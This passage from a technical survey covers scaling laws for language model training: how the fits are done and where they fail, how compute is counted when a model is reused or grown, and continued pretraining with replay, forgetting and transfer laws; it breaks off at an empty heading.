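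The budget affects only E's share of the loss and the size of K, which stretches the valley vertically without moving the parabola's lowest point relative to the true optimum. Each estimate of N_opt is therefore wrong by the same factor, so the fitted exponent is right but the constant in front of it is wrong. With the exponents from the original Chinchilla fit, and model sizes from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimum, the method underestimates the best token count by 5.1%. Sampling only from half to twice the optimum cuts the error to 0.3%. If one exponent is three times the other, the error is 23% with the wider range and 1.7% with the narrower one.

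Researchers also have to choose the model sizes before they know where the optimum is. If the sampled sizes are all on one side of it, the fitted parabola's minimum will be too close to the middle of the sample, even when α and β are equal. If the samples are further off center at larger budgets, the exponent will be wrong too, and the error will grow with extrapolation.

To see what this might cost in practice, Czech and colleagues recovered the fixed-budget runs that Meta had published for Llama 3 and fitted them with both methods. Their parabola fit reproduced Meta's exponent of 0.537. When extrapolated to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations used for Llama 3 405B, it gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than the direct fit did. Loss changes so little near the optimum that this error wastes only 6.5% of the compute, which they price at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9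 million.

Little of that 60% comes from the mathematical asymmetry, since α and β were nearly equal for Llama 3 and asymmetry alone would have led to too few tokens. When Czech and colleagues removed off-center points and budgets whose losses barely curved, nearly all of the waste disappeared. The waste therefore came mainly from the placement of the runs, which a researcher can partly fix while still using parabolas. The 60% estimate assumes the direct fit is correct, and nobody has trained the alternative 405B-scale model to check.

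### Solving for three constants at a time

Czech and colleagues' remedy is variable projection, which makes the direct fit much easier. Once α and β are fixed, the law is a weighted sum of three known columns: ones, N^(−α) and D^(−β). Ordinary least squares then finds the best E, A and B exactly, with no search. The computer tries many pairs of α and β, solves for E, A and B each time, and refines the best pair.

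A search over two constants can be far more thorough than a search over five. A budget of 1,024 starting points gives 32 values each for α and β, but only four values per constant when searching over all five. The curvature also varies much less between directions. In the five-constant version of one test problem, the steepest direction was about 3.5 × 10¹¹ times as sharply curved as the flattest, and with a ratio like that an optimizer can converge on the exponents and stop while A and B are still far off. With variable projection, the ratio was about 11.

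In tests on artificial data with noise, lopsided exponents and drifting samples, the worst error in the exponent of N_opt over 9,216 fits was 34% for variable projection, 44% for Hoffmann and colleagues' version of the direct fit and 716% for parabolas. A direct fit from a single random starting point had a worst error of 296%. Typical errors were about the same for variable projection and a carefully run direct fit, so variable projection is mainly a more reliable and simpler method than the original recipe. Czech and colleagues' version of it minimizes squared errors, so it lacks the original's Huber loss, which limits the influence of odd runs. They usually removed outliers beforehand.

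### Good fits that disagree

Even a perfect search leaves a harder problem. Many different sets of constants can match the same runs almost equally well.

When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five discarded runs back into their data, E rose from 1.82 to 1.89, β from 0.366 to 0.452, and B from about 2,000 to more than 12,000. Both fits predict a loss of about 2.53 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. For Chinchilla, the fit without the five runs predicts 1.97 and the fit with them predicts 2.01. The fit without them also predicts that a loss of 2.01 takes less than a third of Chinchilla's compute. Five runs out of 245 make that much difference because a higher floor with a faster-falling data term gives nearly the same losses as a lower floor with a slower-falling term until the models get large.

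In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how much predictions can differ between fits that match the data equally well. They ran the standard direct fit on four sets of real training runs, including the Chinchilla and Llama 3 data, using a grid of 3,125 starting points. Then they looked for other constants that fitted at least as well but gave the highest or lowest predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

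Some of this spread comes from poor optimization. The standard procedure's fitting loss was between 2% and 180% above the true minimum, and many different mediocre fits can fall in that range. But better optimization doesn't always narrow the spread. On one artificial dataset, two fits that were both within 1% of the minimum differed by a factor of 75.

To locate the true minimum, Mlodozeniec and Frei used a method called branch and bound. They rewrote the law so that raising any constant raises every predicted loss. If each constant has a lower and an upper limit, the possible values form a box, and the predictions at its lowest and highest corners therefore bracket every prediction from inside it. If even the most favorable values in those brackets would fit worse than the best fit so far, the program discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and continues. The final fit has a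 guaranteed maximum distance from the optimum, and a related search gives guaranteed limits on what all near-optimal fits predict at a larger scale.

These ranges show the most extreme predictions among acceptable fits. They aren't confidence intervals, because they don't measure how probable each prediction is. A 300-fold extrapolation is also long, although Gadre and colleagues' overtraining forecast missed by only 0.7% at a similar distance. Still, a researcher who reports one curve has usually picked it from a wide range of curves, and the choice may depend on details as arbitrary as the grid of starting points.

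### Errors in counting parameters

The data used in a fit can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that three readings of the Chinchilla model sizes all led to about 20 tokens per parameter. They then deliberately distorted the sizes and refit the law after each distortion.

Multiplying every model size by the same factor did little harm. The fit absorbed the factor into A and left α unchanged, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters shifted but stayed constant as compute grew. Random errors mostly widened the confidence intervals. Shifting every size by a constant did much more harm. The fitted α rose from 0.20 with about 40 million parameters subtracted to 0.48 with about 40 million added, and the best ratio began to rise or fall with compute. Adding 40 million parameters nearly doubles the size of the smallest model, which has 42 million, but increases a 16-billion-parameter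 model by only 0.25%, so it bends the line whose slope is α.

An error of this kind helps explain the biggest disagreement in the field. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that N_opt grows as C^0.88, or as C^0.73 after a correction for batch size, the amount of text processed in each training step. Hoffmann and colleagues found about C^0.5 and suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused the difference. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by rebuilding Kaplan and colleagues' setup and changing one thing at a time. They trained models with 5 to 901 million parameters on two datasets, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb, in more than 900 runs.

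| Setup | Exponent of N_opt, OpenWebText2 | Exponent of N_opt, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Final layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay added | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

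The final layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of both the parameter count and the compute. This understated the compute by around 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

The warmup was also too long for small models. Kaplan and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. A small model would ideally have finished training before then, but it had to train longer to get past the warmup. This made the best token count at small budgets look higher than it was. The token count then seemed to need little increase as budgets grew, so it looked best to spend most of the added compute on more parameters. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

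The last big change was to the optimizer's settings. With the original batch of about half a million tokens, the best small models got only a few hundred updates. Choosing the batch size and learning rate for each model size, and adjusting how the optimizer averages over past steps, brought the exponent to about 0.5. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute, the resulting law gave an optimal model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

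Learning-rate decay changed the exponent by only 0.03, although Hoffmann and colleagues suspected it was the main cause of the disagreement. Decay does lower the loss, and by more at larger budgets. But the final setup used a constant learning rate and still gave the Chinchilla allocation, so mismatched decay can't be the main cause. A smaller study by Pearce and Song independently identified the final layer as a cause and also found that decay wasn't needed.

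All three faults matter most for small models. As models grow, the final layer becomes a tiny share of the total, a fixed warmup becomes short compared with the run, and the loss becomes less sensitive to the optimizer's settings. But most researchers can afford to train only small models, and nearly all experiments on reuse use them. If one setting suits the smallest models badly, its effect on their loss can look like an effect of scale in the fit.

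### What a sound fit reports

Readers cannot check many published laws for such problems. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and most did not report any meaningful test of the law. The papers that gave the number of data points usually had fewer than 50.

Li and colleagues also refitted several datasets under different choices. On the recovered Chinchilla data, starting the search from the published constants led to a fit almost identical to the published one, although the full grid found a better fit elsewhere. The results also depended on which runs they included. When they kept only models trained on at most 18 tokens per parameter, the predicted optimum at large budgets was below 18, and when they kept only those with at least 22, it was above 22. A study whose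 runs all use about 20 tokens per parameter is therefore weak evidence that 20 is optimal.

The most convincing check is a larger run that was not used in the fit. Porian and colleagues trained one 901-million-parameter model at about three times the highest budget in their data, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends such tests and also advises examining individual prediction errors. For example, if the errors are all positive for large models, the formula is probably missing something, even if the average error is small. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) also recommends repeating runs with different random seeds to estimate how much of an error is noise.

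A sound report also gives intervals for both the constants and the predictions. In the refit, the standard error of B is more than half of B, but a higher B usually comes with a higher β, and the two changes nearly cancel in predictions within the range of the data. Separate error bars for the five constants don't show this relationship. Publishing the full set of bootstrap fits preserves it and lets others calculate the uncertainty in any other quantity, such as the point at which training from scratch overtakes reuse.

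Because of the same relationship, the constants need more digits than their accuracy seems to justify. In the refit, β is uncertain in its second decimal place, but four decimals are still useful because the fitted B goes with one particular β. Rounding β alone changes the data term. At 10 trillion tokens, the change can be as large as 16% if β is rounded to two decimals, 1.5% if rounded to three, and 0.15% if rounded to four.

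## What counts as saving compute

Even with a well-fitted scaling law, people can disagree about whether reusing a model saved compute, usually because they differ on whether to count the base model's training.

### With and without the base model

Take an invented case. A laboratory has a base model with 1.75 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens. It grows the model to 7 billion parameters (g = 4) and trains the result on another 150 billion tokens. The final loss is 2.131, which is also what the refitted Chinchilla law predicts for a new 7-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. The 6ND rule gives the compute:

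| | Operations | Same compute in tokens of the 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.05 × 10²² | 250 billion |
| Second stage | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 150 billion |
| Both stages | 1.68 × 10²² | 400 billion |
| New model from scratch | 1.26 × 10²² | 300 billion |

Extra-compute accounting counts only the compute used after reuse begins. By that count, the laboratory saved half the compute needed to train a new model. Total-compute accounting also includes the base model's training, and by that count the laboratory used a third more compute than training a new model would have.

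The last column counts D1 tokens of base training as D1/g tokens at the final size, because training a base model with N/g parameters on D1 tokens takes 6·(N/g)·D1 operations, the same as 6·N·(D1/g). Adding the D2 tokens used to train the grown model gives a total of D1/g + D2. In *Stacking Your Transformers*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2024) grew a base model from 400 million parameters to 1.1 billion, with g at about 4. They counted its 10 billion training tokens as 2.5 billion and trained the grown model on 97.5 billion more, to match the compute of a new model trained on 100 billion.

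The conversion slightly understates the base model's compute because g excludes embeddings. With embeddings included, the base model had more than a third of the final parameters, which would make its compute equivalent to 3.6 billion tokens. The true figure is between the two estimates because only one of the two embedding tables involves much arithmetic. An error of a billion tokens in 100 billion is too small to matter, but it would grow in proportion to the length of the base model's training.

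### Who can treat the base model as free

Someone who downloads an open model such as Apertus can use extra-compute accounting, because others have already trained the model and training a new one instead would not recover the compute they spent. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) make the same argument in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* for ignoring pretraining compute when a suitable model already exists.

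A laboratory with an old checkpoint can't recover the compute it spent training it. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, point out that developers routinely produce small models while tuning their settings and then discard them. When a laboratory decides what to do with such a model, only the additional compute matters. But it can't use that figure to claim that growth reduces the compute needed for large models in general, because its next project may not start with an existing checkpoint.

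How compute is counted also changes which checkpoint looks best. When Wang and colleagues gave every grown model the same additional compute, all of them beat a model trained from scratch, and those grown from later checkpoints generally did better. When they held total compute fixed, grown models did about as well as models trained from scratch, and those grown from the latest checkpoints did worse because too little compute remained for the second stage.

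A laboratory that is planning both stages must count the compute used in both, since it could still spend the first stage's compute on the large model. Du and colleagues write the budget as C = C1 + C2, with one term for each stage, and look for the split that gives the lowest loss.

There are also intermediate cases, where the base model has other uses. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked through a similar problem for distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities given by a "teacher" model. Their cost formula amounts to

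C = student training + δ₁ · (running the teacher) + δ₂ · (training the teacher)

where each δ is between 0 and 1, depending on how much of that cost belongs to the project. If the teacher already exists or will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary training up to a compute level that rises with the student's size. If a developer must train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training gives the lower loss.

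In the invented case, if two projects split the base model's compute equally, each one's share is 125 billion tokens' worth. The grown model then uses 275 billion tokens' worth in total, slightly less than the new model's 300 billion.

### From-scratch equivalent tokens

In a real case, nobody hands the laboratory the figure of 300 billion. It has a reused model with a measured loss L, and it needs to know how many tokens a new model of the same size would take to reach that loss. The joint loss law gives the answer when solved for D. Moving the first two terms to the other side leaves

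B/D^β = L − E − A/N^α

and therefore

D = (B/(L − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

This D is the number of from-scratch equivalent tokens. Hernandez and colleagues introduced the idea as "total effective data", and called the part beyond the second-stage data "effective data transferred". In one of their examples, a model with 40 million parameters trained on ordinary text and then on 300,000 characters of Python code. A model trained only on Python would have needed about 1,000 times as much code to reach the same loss. In the invented case, the amount transferred is 300 − 150 = 150 billion tokens, so the base model's training used 250 billion tokens to replace 150 billion tokens of training from scratch.

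The same formula also shows how many tokens a small difference in loss is worth. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, the refitted constants give

L = 1.8172 + 0.1815 + 0.1321 = 2.131

Suppose the reused model reached 2.121 instead, an improvement of 0.01. The data term would have to fall from 0.1321 to 0.1221, so

D = (2085.43/0.1221)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 372 billion

At 300 billion tokens, the 0.01 improvement in loss is worth about 72 billion further tokens, or 24% more training. At 2 trillion tokens, where the curve is flatter, the same improvement is worth about 1.1 trillion. The formula can't give a token count for a loss below 1.999, because the loss of a new model of this size would level off there.

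This makes the result sensitive to errors in the fit. With the more precise of DeepMind's original constants, the 0.01 corresponds to 53 billion tokens instead of 72 billion. In the invented case, a loss just 0.013 lower would raise the from-scratch equivalent to 400 billion tokens and eliminate the deficit under total-compute accounting. Gadre and colleagues' forecast for an overtrained model was off by about that much.

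A researcher should fit the scaling law to models trained from scratch on the same data with the same settings, and ideally train one of them long enough to reach the reused model's loss.

### The ideal case

It helps to know what the best plausible result would look like. Suppose the second stage keeps the same model size and draws on the same data, and restarting training does no damage. The second stage then simply continues the first. In this case Liew and Kato expect the loss to depend only on the sum of the two token counts:

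L = E + A·(D1 + D2)^(−α)

A new model would need D1 + D2 tokens to match it, while the reused one needs only D2 more. Under extra-compute accounting, the saving as a share of the from-scratch cost is

D1/(D1 + D2)

Reuse always saves D1 tokens, but this is a smaller share of the total when the second stage is longer. The table shows this for a 7-billion-parameter model with a D1 of 300 billion tokens. The last column uses the refitted law to compare the reused model with a new one trained on D2 tokens.

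| Second-stage tokens | From-scratch equivalent tokens | Compute saved | Loss advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 400 billion | 75% | 0.079 |
| 300 billion | 600 billion | 50% | 0.030 |
| 900 billion | 1.2 trillion | 25% | 0.009 |
| 3 trillion | 3.3 trillion | 9% | 0.002 |

The saving in the last row would be hard to detect. Liew and Kato estimated the random error in a single loss at 0.0012 to 0.0016 for their 1-billion-parameter models, which is nearly as large as the advantage in loss.

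The 70B version of Apertus 1.5 was trained on 15 trillion tokens and then about 2 trillion more, so the ideal saving would be 88%, but its new data and difficult restart did not meet the conditions. Liew and Kato cite one case that matched the ideal in tokens, although the model changed from dense to mixture-of-experts. The dense model had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, and a developer converted it and trained it on 0.4 trillion more. A new mixture-of-experts model would have needed 2.4 trillion.

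Total-compute accounting counts all D1 + D2 tokens either way, so the ideal case saves nothing. Growth has an advantage because its first-stage tokens take less compute. If each were as useful as a token of training at the final size, growth would save the compute of D1·(1 − 1/g) final-size tokens, even with the base model included. In practice they may be much less useful, as in the invented case.

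### Speedup and saving

Papers often report a percentage speedup, which is easy to mistake for the percentage of compute saved. Du and colleagues define it as

speedup = C_scratch/C_reuse − 1

where both runs reach the same loss. The share of compute saved is

saving = 1 − C_reuse/C_scratch = speedup/(1 + speedup)

Their best-known result is a "54.6% speedup" for a 7-billion-parameter model. The grown model matched a new one trained on 300 billion tokens while using the compute of 194 billion, including its base model's training, which is 35% less compute. A 100% speedup means half the compute, and a 300% speedup means a quarter of it. When a method does worse than training from scratch, the speedup is negative, and its percentage is smaller than the percentage of extra compute. The invented case has a speedup of −25% under total-compute accounting, which means 33% more compute.

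Training with fewer operations doesn't necessarily take less time. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) note in *No Train No Gain* that counting operations ignores the time a computer spends moving data. Wall-clock time is also an imperfect measure, because it varies between machines and even between runs on the same machine. They propose measuring how long one training step takes on a fixed reference machine and multiplying by the number of steps.

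### The break-even token count

The break-even token count, D_BE, is the token budget beyond which training from scratch does at least as well as reuse. Extra-compute accounting compares a new model trained on D tokens with a reused model trained on D second-stage tokens. Under total-compute accounting, the reused model is trained on only D − D1/g second-stage tokens, where g is 1 for continued pretraining.

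The total-compute test is much easier to fail than the extra-compute test. Reuse fails the total-compute test as soon as the base model's training saves less compute than it used. It fails the extra-compute test only if the reused model does no better than a new one trained on the same number of second-stage tokens, which would mean the first stage gave no benefit or did harm. In the ideal case, the reused model's advantage shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, so there is no break-even point.

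Anyone reporting D_BE therefore needs to state which compute they count, the value of D1 and, for growth, the value of g. They also need to state whether D1 stays fixed as the budget grows. In one estimate, Liew and Kato set D1 = D2 = D, so a larger budget also means a longer-trained base model, but they don't count that model's compute in the comparison.

The comparison assumes that a new model would be the same size as the final model, but a developer who is free to choose might prefer another size. According to the refitted law, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on about 200 billion tokens would match the invented model's loss with 5% less compute than the 7-billion-parameter one. That gap is small, but it becomes large when the final model is heavily overtrained. Reuse could then appear to save compute only because a new model of that size needs much more compute than a larger one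 to reach the same loss.

A comparison must specify the data for both training stages and the held-out text. A model pretrained on web pages and then trained on code may break even at different token counts when evaluated on code and on web pages.

The learning-rate schedule can create a false advantage. Suppose two methods are scheduled for the same number of steps, but one takes less time per step and finishes first. Comparing the losses at that moment puts the slower run at a disadvantage because its learning rate has not finished decaying. Kaddour and colleagues found this flaw in several papers on efficient training, including the one that introduced layer stacking. Du and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. They set long cosine schedules and trained until higher-priority jobs interrupted the runs.

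The break-even point can also depend on how success is measured. Kaddour and colleagues trained T5, an older type of language model, for 6, 12 and 24 hours of reference time, with the learning rate fully decayed by the end of each run. Stacking gave a lower training loss than ordinary training at every length, though the gap had almost closed by 24 hours. On a test of following instructions, the stacked model scored higher after 6 hours (38.9 against 34.2) but slightly lower after 24 (38.9 against 39.5).

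## Continuing to train a model on new data

In the ideal case for reuse, each first-stage token replaces one second-stage token. Developers rarely get close to this because they usually continue pretraining to add something the base model lacks, such as another language or a specialist field. A model learns a little about programming from English text, since code contains English names and comments, but it surely learns less from a billion tokens of English than from a billion tokens of code.

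### How much Python is English text worth?

Hernandez and colleagues measured the exchange rate in 2021. They trained some models on Python code alone and others on ordinary text followed by Python, and varied both the model size and the amount of Python by a factor of about 10,000. For small amounts of Python, the effective data transferred, D_T (the extra Python that a new model would need to match one that started on text), follows a power law:

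D_T = k·(D_F)^α·N^β

D_F is the amount of Python data in characters, and N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. These exponents are unrelated to the α and β of the joint loss law.

Ten times as much Python increases D_T by only about half, so pretraining multiplies a large dataset by much less than a small one. Ten times as many parameters increases D_T 2.4-fold, about as much as a hundred times as much Python would. For the earlier example with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 470 times the Python data. The measured figure was about 1,000 times, so the fit can be off by a factor of two at a single point.

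They also pretrained models on an equal mixture of text and code in other programming languages. This raised k to 210,000 and lowered α to 0.096, but β stayed at 0.38. In the same example, D_T would be nearly four times as large. They suggested that β depends on the model architecture and the target data, and that α measures how close the pretraining data is to the target data, with lower values for closer data.

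Some of the apparent transfer could have come from stray Python in the ordinary text. The larger models predicted Python about as well as if 0.3% of their pretraining text had been Python, so Hernandez and colleagues deliberately added that much. If the text had already contained 0.3% Python, this would have doubled the effective amount of Python. The effective amount rose 4.5-fold instead, so most of the effect was real transfer.

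### Ossification

The power law holds only while Python is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as at most a tenth of the Python that would bring a new model within about 1% of its best possible loss. With much more Python than that, pretraining on text could raise the final loss, as it did for models with 1 million parameters trained on more than 100 million characters of Python. Small pretrained models didn't catch up with models trained from scratch even when given 10 or 100 times the Python that a new model could make good use of. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification. Pretraining seems to set the weights in a way that later training can't fully undo.

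Poor tuning might explain this result, because a badly restarted run could look just like an ossified one. Hernandez and colleagues used training settings tuned for models trained from scratch on ordinary text, tried only a few other learning rates, and did not investigate whether better tuning would remove the effect. They also warned that larger models might behave differently.

### Raising the learning rate again

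Raising the learning rate again, which is called re-warming, can increase the loss on text that the base model already predicts well, as it did for Apertus 1.5. But if the developer keeps the rate low, the model learns slowly from the new text. Training on the new text also moves the parameters away from values that suited the old text. A severe rise in the loss on old text is called catastrophic forgetting.

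Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, separated the effect of re-warming the learning rate from the effect of changing the data. They trained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, raised the learning rate back to its original peak, and continued with SlimPajama, a newer English collection from similar sources. The loss on the Pile rose by as much as 0.35. When they continued with the Pile itself instead, the loss still rose by 0.1, and the model was slow to recover. Re-warming alone can therefore account for a good part of the early rise in loss.

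They still recommend re-warming the learning rate, because models that re-warmed and then lowered the rate again (re-decay) reached a lower loss on the new data than models that kept the rate constant, whether low or high. With a higher peak rate, models learned more from the new data but forgot more of the old. After 50 billion tokens, runs with short and long warmups had nearly the same loss.

To limit forgetting, the developer can mix some of the old data into the second stage, which is called replay. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, each replayed token replaced a new one, so replay added no compute. It helped most when the new data were very different from the old. Training on 200 billion tokens of German web text without replay raised the model's loss on the Pile from 2.17 to 3.56. With 1% replay the loss ended at 2.83, and with 25% at 2.33. The loss on German was 1.11 without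 replay and 1.16 with 25%, so 25% replay preserved most of the model's performance in English and made its German only slightly worse.

### Against retraining on everything

A developer who wants a model to handle both old and new text can instead train a new one on all of it. Ibrahim and colleagues did this at two model sizes. Their continued models trained on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama or 200 billion of German in the second stage. The new models trained on the Pile and the added data together, for a total of 600 or 500 billion tokens.

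| Model size and new data | Training | Loss on the Pile | Loss on new data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 million, SlimPajama | Continued, no replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| | Continued, 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| | New model on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| 405 million, German | Continued, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| | Continued, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| | New model on both | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
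| 9.6 billion, SlimPajama | Continued, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| | Continued, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| | New model on both | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

With replay, the continued models came within 0.02 of the models trained from scratch on average. They needed 50% less compute for SlimPajama and 60% less for German under extra-compute accounting, but saved none under total-compute accounting.

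The continued model did worse on the Pile than the averages suggest. The larger base model had a loss of 1.75 there. Retraining on everything improved that to 1.72, while continuing with 5% replay worsened it to 1.79. The gap of 0.07 is large for a model of this size, since in the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model, an improvement of 0.01 took about a quarter more training. The continued model did better on SlimPajama, but only by 0.02, less than a third of that gap. Average accuracy on standard tests was close (47.7% against 48.0%), but on MMLU the continued model scored 29% and the new one 38%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that the limited amount of training data explained this, but they trained each model only once, so it's hard to know.

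More replay can close the gap on old text. When Ibrahim and colleagues used replay for half of the German stage, the average loss fell to 1.73, slightly lower than with retraining, although the model had seen only half as much German.

If only performance on the new data matters, the continued model should be compared with a new model trained on those data alone. At 405 million parameters, the new models had losses of 2.53 on SlimPajama and 1.17 on German, while the models continued without replay had lower losses of 2.50 and 1.11. This is some evidence against ossification as a general rule. Pretraining on the Pile helped even though the SlimPajama run used about 740 second-stage tokens per parameter, far more than the compute-optimal ratio for a new model.

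### Starting from the old minimum instead

Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) give different advice on the learning rate in *Reuse, Don't Retrain*. The Nvidia team took a 15-billion-parameter model already trained on 8 trillion tokens and, in most tests, trained it on 300 billion more. Their best schedule started at the low rate the first stage had ended on and decreased to a hundredth of that. Raising the rate before lowering it made the model less accurate.

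The difference in data probably explains much of the disagreement. Parmar and colleagues took nearly all their second-stage text from the same sources as the first stage, but gave the better sources more weight. The only new source was a set of questions and answers with 2.8 billion tokens. They wanted to improve a general model without shifting its focus much, and a model with so little to relearn may gain nothing from large parameter updates.

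The order of the data also mattered. The base model averaged 48.9% on four tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Training on another 300 billion tokens of the original mixture raised this to 51.5%. Adding the questions and answers throughout gave 53.4%, and saving them for the last 50 billion tokens gave 54.3%. After further tuning, the full recipe was 9% better than more training on the original mixture. That figure compares two ways of continuing to train the same model, so it doesn't measure how much compute reuse saves over training a new one.

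### Adding the base model to the loss law

Researchers have extended the joint loss law to reused models in several ways, depending on which quantities they could afford to vary.

In *Breaking Language Barriers* (2024), Zheng and colleagues studied models that moved from English to Chinese. Their law, with D2 for the Chinese tokens, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D2^β·N^γ)

The first two terms work as they do for a new model. The last term depends on both data and model size. Because N^γ is in its denominator, a larger model needs fewer Chinese tokens to reduce the term by the same amount. When γ is zero, the formula becomes the ordinary joint law. In one comparison, a model with about 5 billion parameters that was first trained on English needed 70 billion tokens to match a new model trained on 110 billion, which is 36% fewer if the English training is not counted.

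This law treats the second stage as a single kind of text. Que and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, added the mixture ratio r, the share of second-stage tokens that comes from the kind of text on which the loss is measured. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the law in a form equivalent to

L = E + A/N^α + B·r^η/D2^β + K/(r + ε)

The term K/(r + ε) is the extra loss from having too little relevant text in the mixture. Here r is the share of the mixture that is relevant, and the small constant ε keeps the term finite when r is zero. The factor r^η makes further training more useful when r is larger. When r is zero, the data term disappears, and training on more tokens does not lower the loss on the relevant kind of text.

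Que and colleagues fit the formula separately for general and specialist text. Raising the specialist share lowers the specialist loss and tends to raise the general loss, because it reduces the share of general text. A developer can then find the mixture that minimizes specialist loss while keeping general loss acceptable, or the best mixture when specialist text is scarce. For a new field, Que and colleagues add a coefficient that summarizes how the field behaves, so developers don't have to repeat the whole set of experiments.

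Both laws leave out the length of the first stage, which affects the result only through the fitted constants. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, made it a variable, using a law that Mikami and colleagues had proposed for image models:

L = (A·p^(−α) + G)·f^(−β) + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the amount of new data. More pretraining shrinks A·p^(−α) toward zero but does not change G, the transfer gap. Only new data can reduce the loss that comes from G. In this law, the effects of pretraining and new data multiply, so each doubling of f reduces the loss by less when the model is already well pretrained.

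Barnett took checkpoints from the training of a 2.8-billion-parameter model and trained them further on five small datasets, in 750 runs. For the final checkpoint, which had trained for 143,000 steps, we can use his fitted constants to compare continuing pretraining forever on the original data with raising the new data from 500 to 1,000 tokens.

| New data | Transfer gap G | Loss reduction from unlimited pretraining | Loss reduction from doubling the new data |
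|---|---|---|---|
| Invented encyclopedia | 2.57 | 0.023 | 0.100 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.047 | 0.054 |
| Enron company emails | 0.60 | 0.048 | 0.028 |
| Cat genome | 0.55 | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.006 |

For the encyclopedia, which describes people in a fictional universe, 500 more tokens help more than any amount of ordinary pretraining, whereas ordinary pretraining helps more for the mathematics papers.

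However, the transfer gap is only an indirect measure of how far a dataset is from the pretraining data. A cat genome is nothing like English, but its gap is only 0.55. Barnett attributes this to the genome's high irreducible loss of 2.68, which means the sequence has little learnable structure for pretraining to miss. The Enron emails were part of the pretraining data, yet their gap is more than three times that of the mathematics papers, which were not. Barnett's datasets were tiny, at most about 1,100 tokens, and he studied only one model size. He suggests that larger models may have smaller gaps, but he didn't test this.

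No law here includes N, D1 and D2 together. Liew and Kato's law for two training stages is an attempt to do that.

### Following the loss step by step

These formulas predict the loss at the end of the second stage, but developers also need to know during a run whether a rising loss is temporary. In *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) modelled the whole loss curve. They trained models with 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters on web text and then on a collection of specialist text. For comparison, they trained one model only on web text and another on the specialist text from the beginning. The continued model's loss started on the web-text model's curve and moved toward the specialist model's curve.

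Write S1 and S2 for the learning rates added up over all the steps of each stage, which measures the amount of training better than a count of steps. Their law is then

L = E + A·(S1 + S2)^(−α) − c1·R1 − c2·R2 + B·[1 − (1 + k·S2)^(−β)]

R1 and R2 account for the drop in loss when the learning rate decays. They grow as the rate falls and as training continues at the lower rate. The terms before the last one predict what the loss would have been if the data had stayed the same. The last term is the effect of the change in data. It is zero when the second stage begins and approaches B as training continues, quickly at first and then more slowly. B is positive for the loss on old text, which rises because of the change, and negative for the loss on new text.

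Wang, Tissue and colleagues found that this last term was nearly the same whichever checkpoint they started from and didn't depend on model size. Replaying the original training data made it smaller. It was steeper when the new data was less like the original data, so legal text changed the loss faster than the general knowledge collection did.

The two comparison curves also determine whether the loss on old text can recover. Suppose a model trained only on the new text would eventually reach a loss of 2.5 on the old text. A weak base model that starts at 2.7 may get worse at first and then improve past its starting point. A stronger base model that starts at 2.3 will not return to 2.3, however long the second stage lasts, unless the developer replays old data. A better base model can therefore lose more of its performance on old text.

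Under this law, the benefit of the first training stage fades until the continued model performs like one trained on the new text from the start. The first stage never hurts performance, so the law doesn't describe the ossified models of Hernandez and colleagues, which did worse because of their pretraining.

### Equivalent compute

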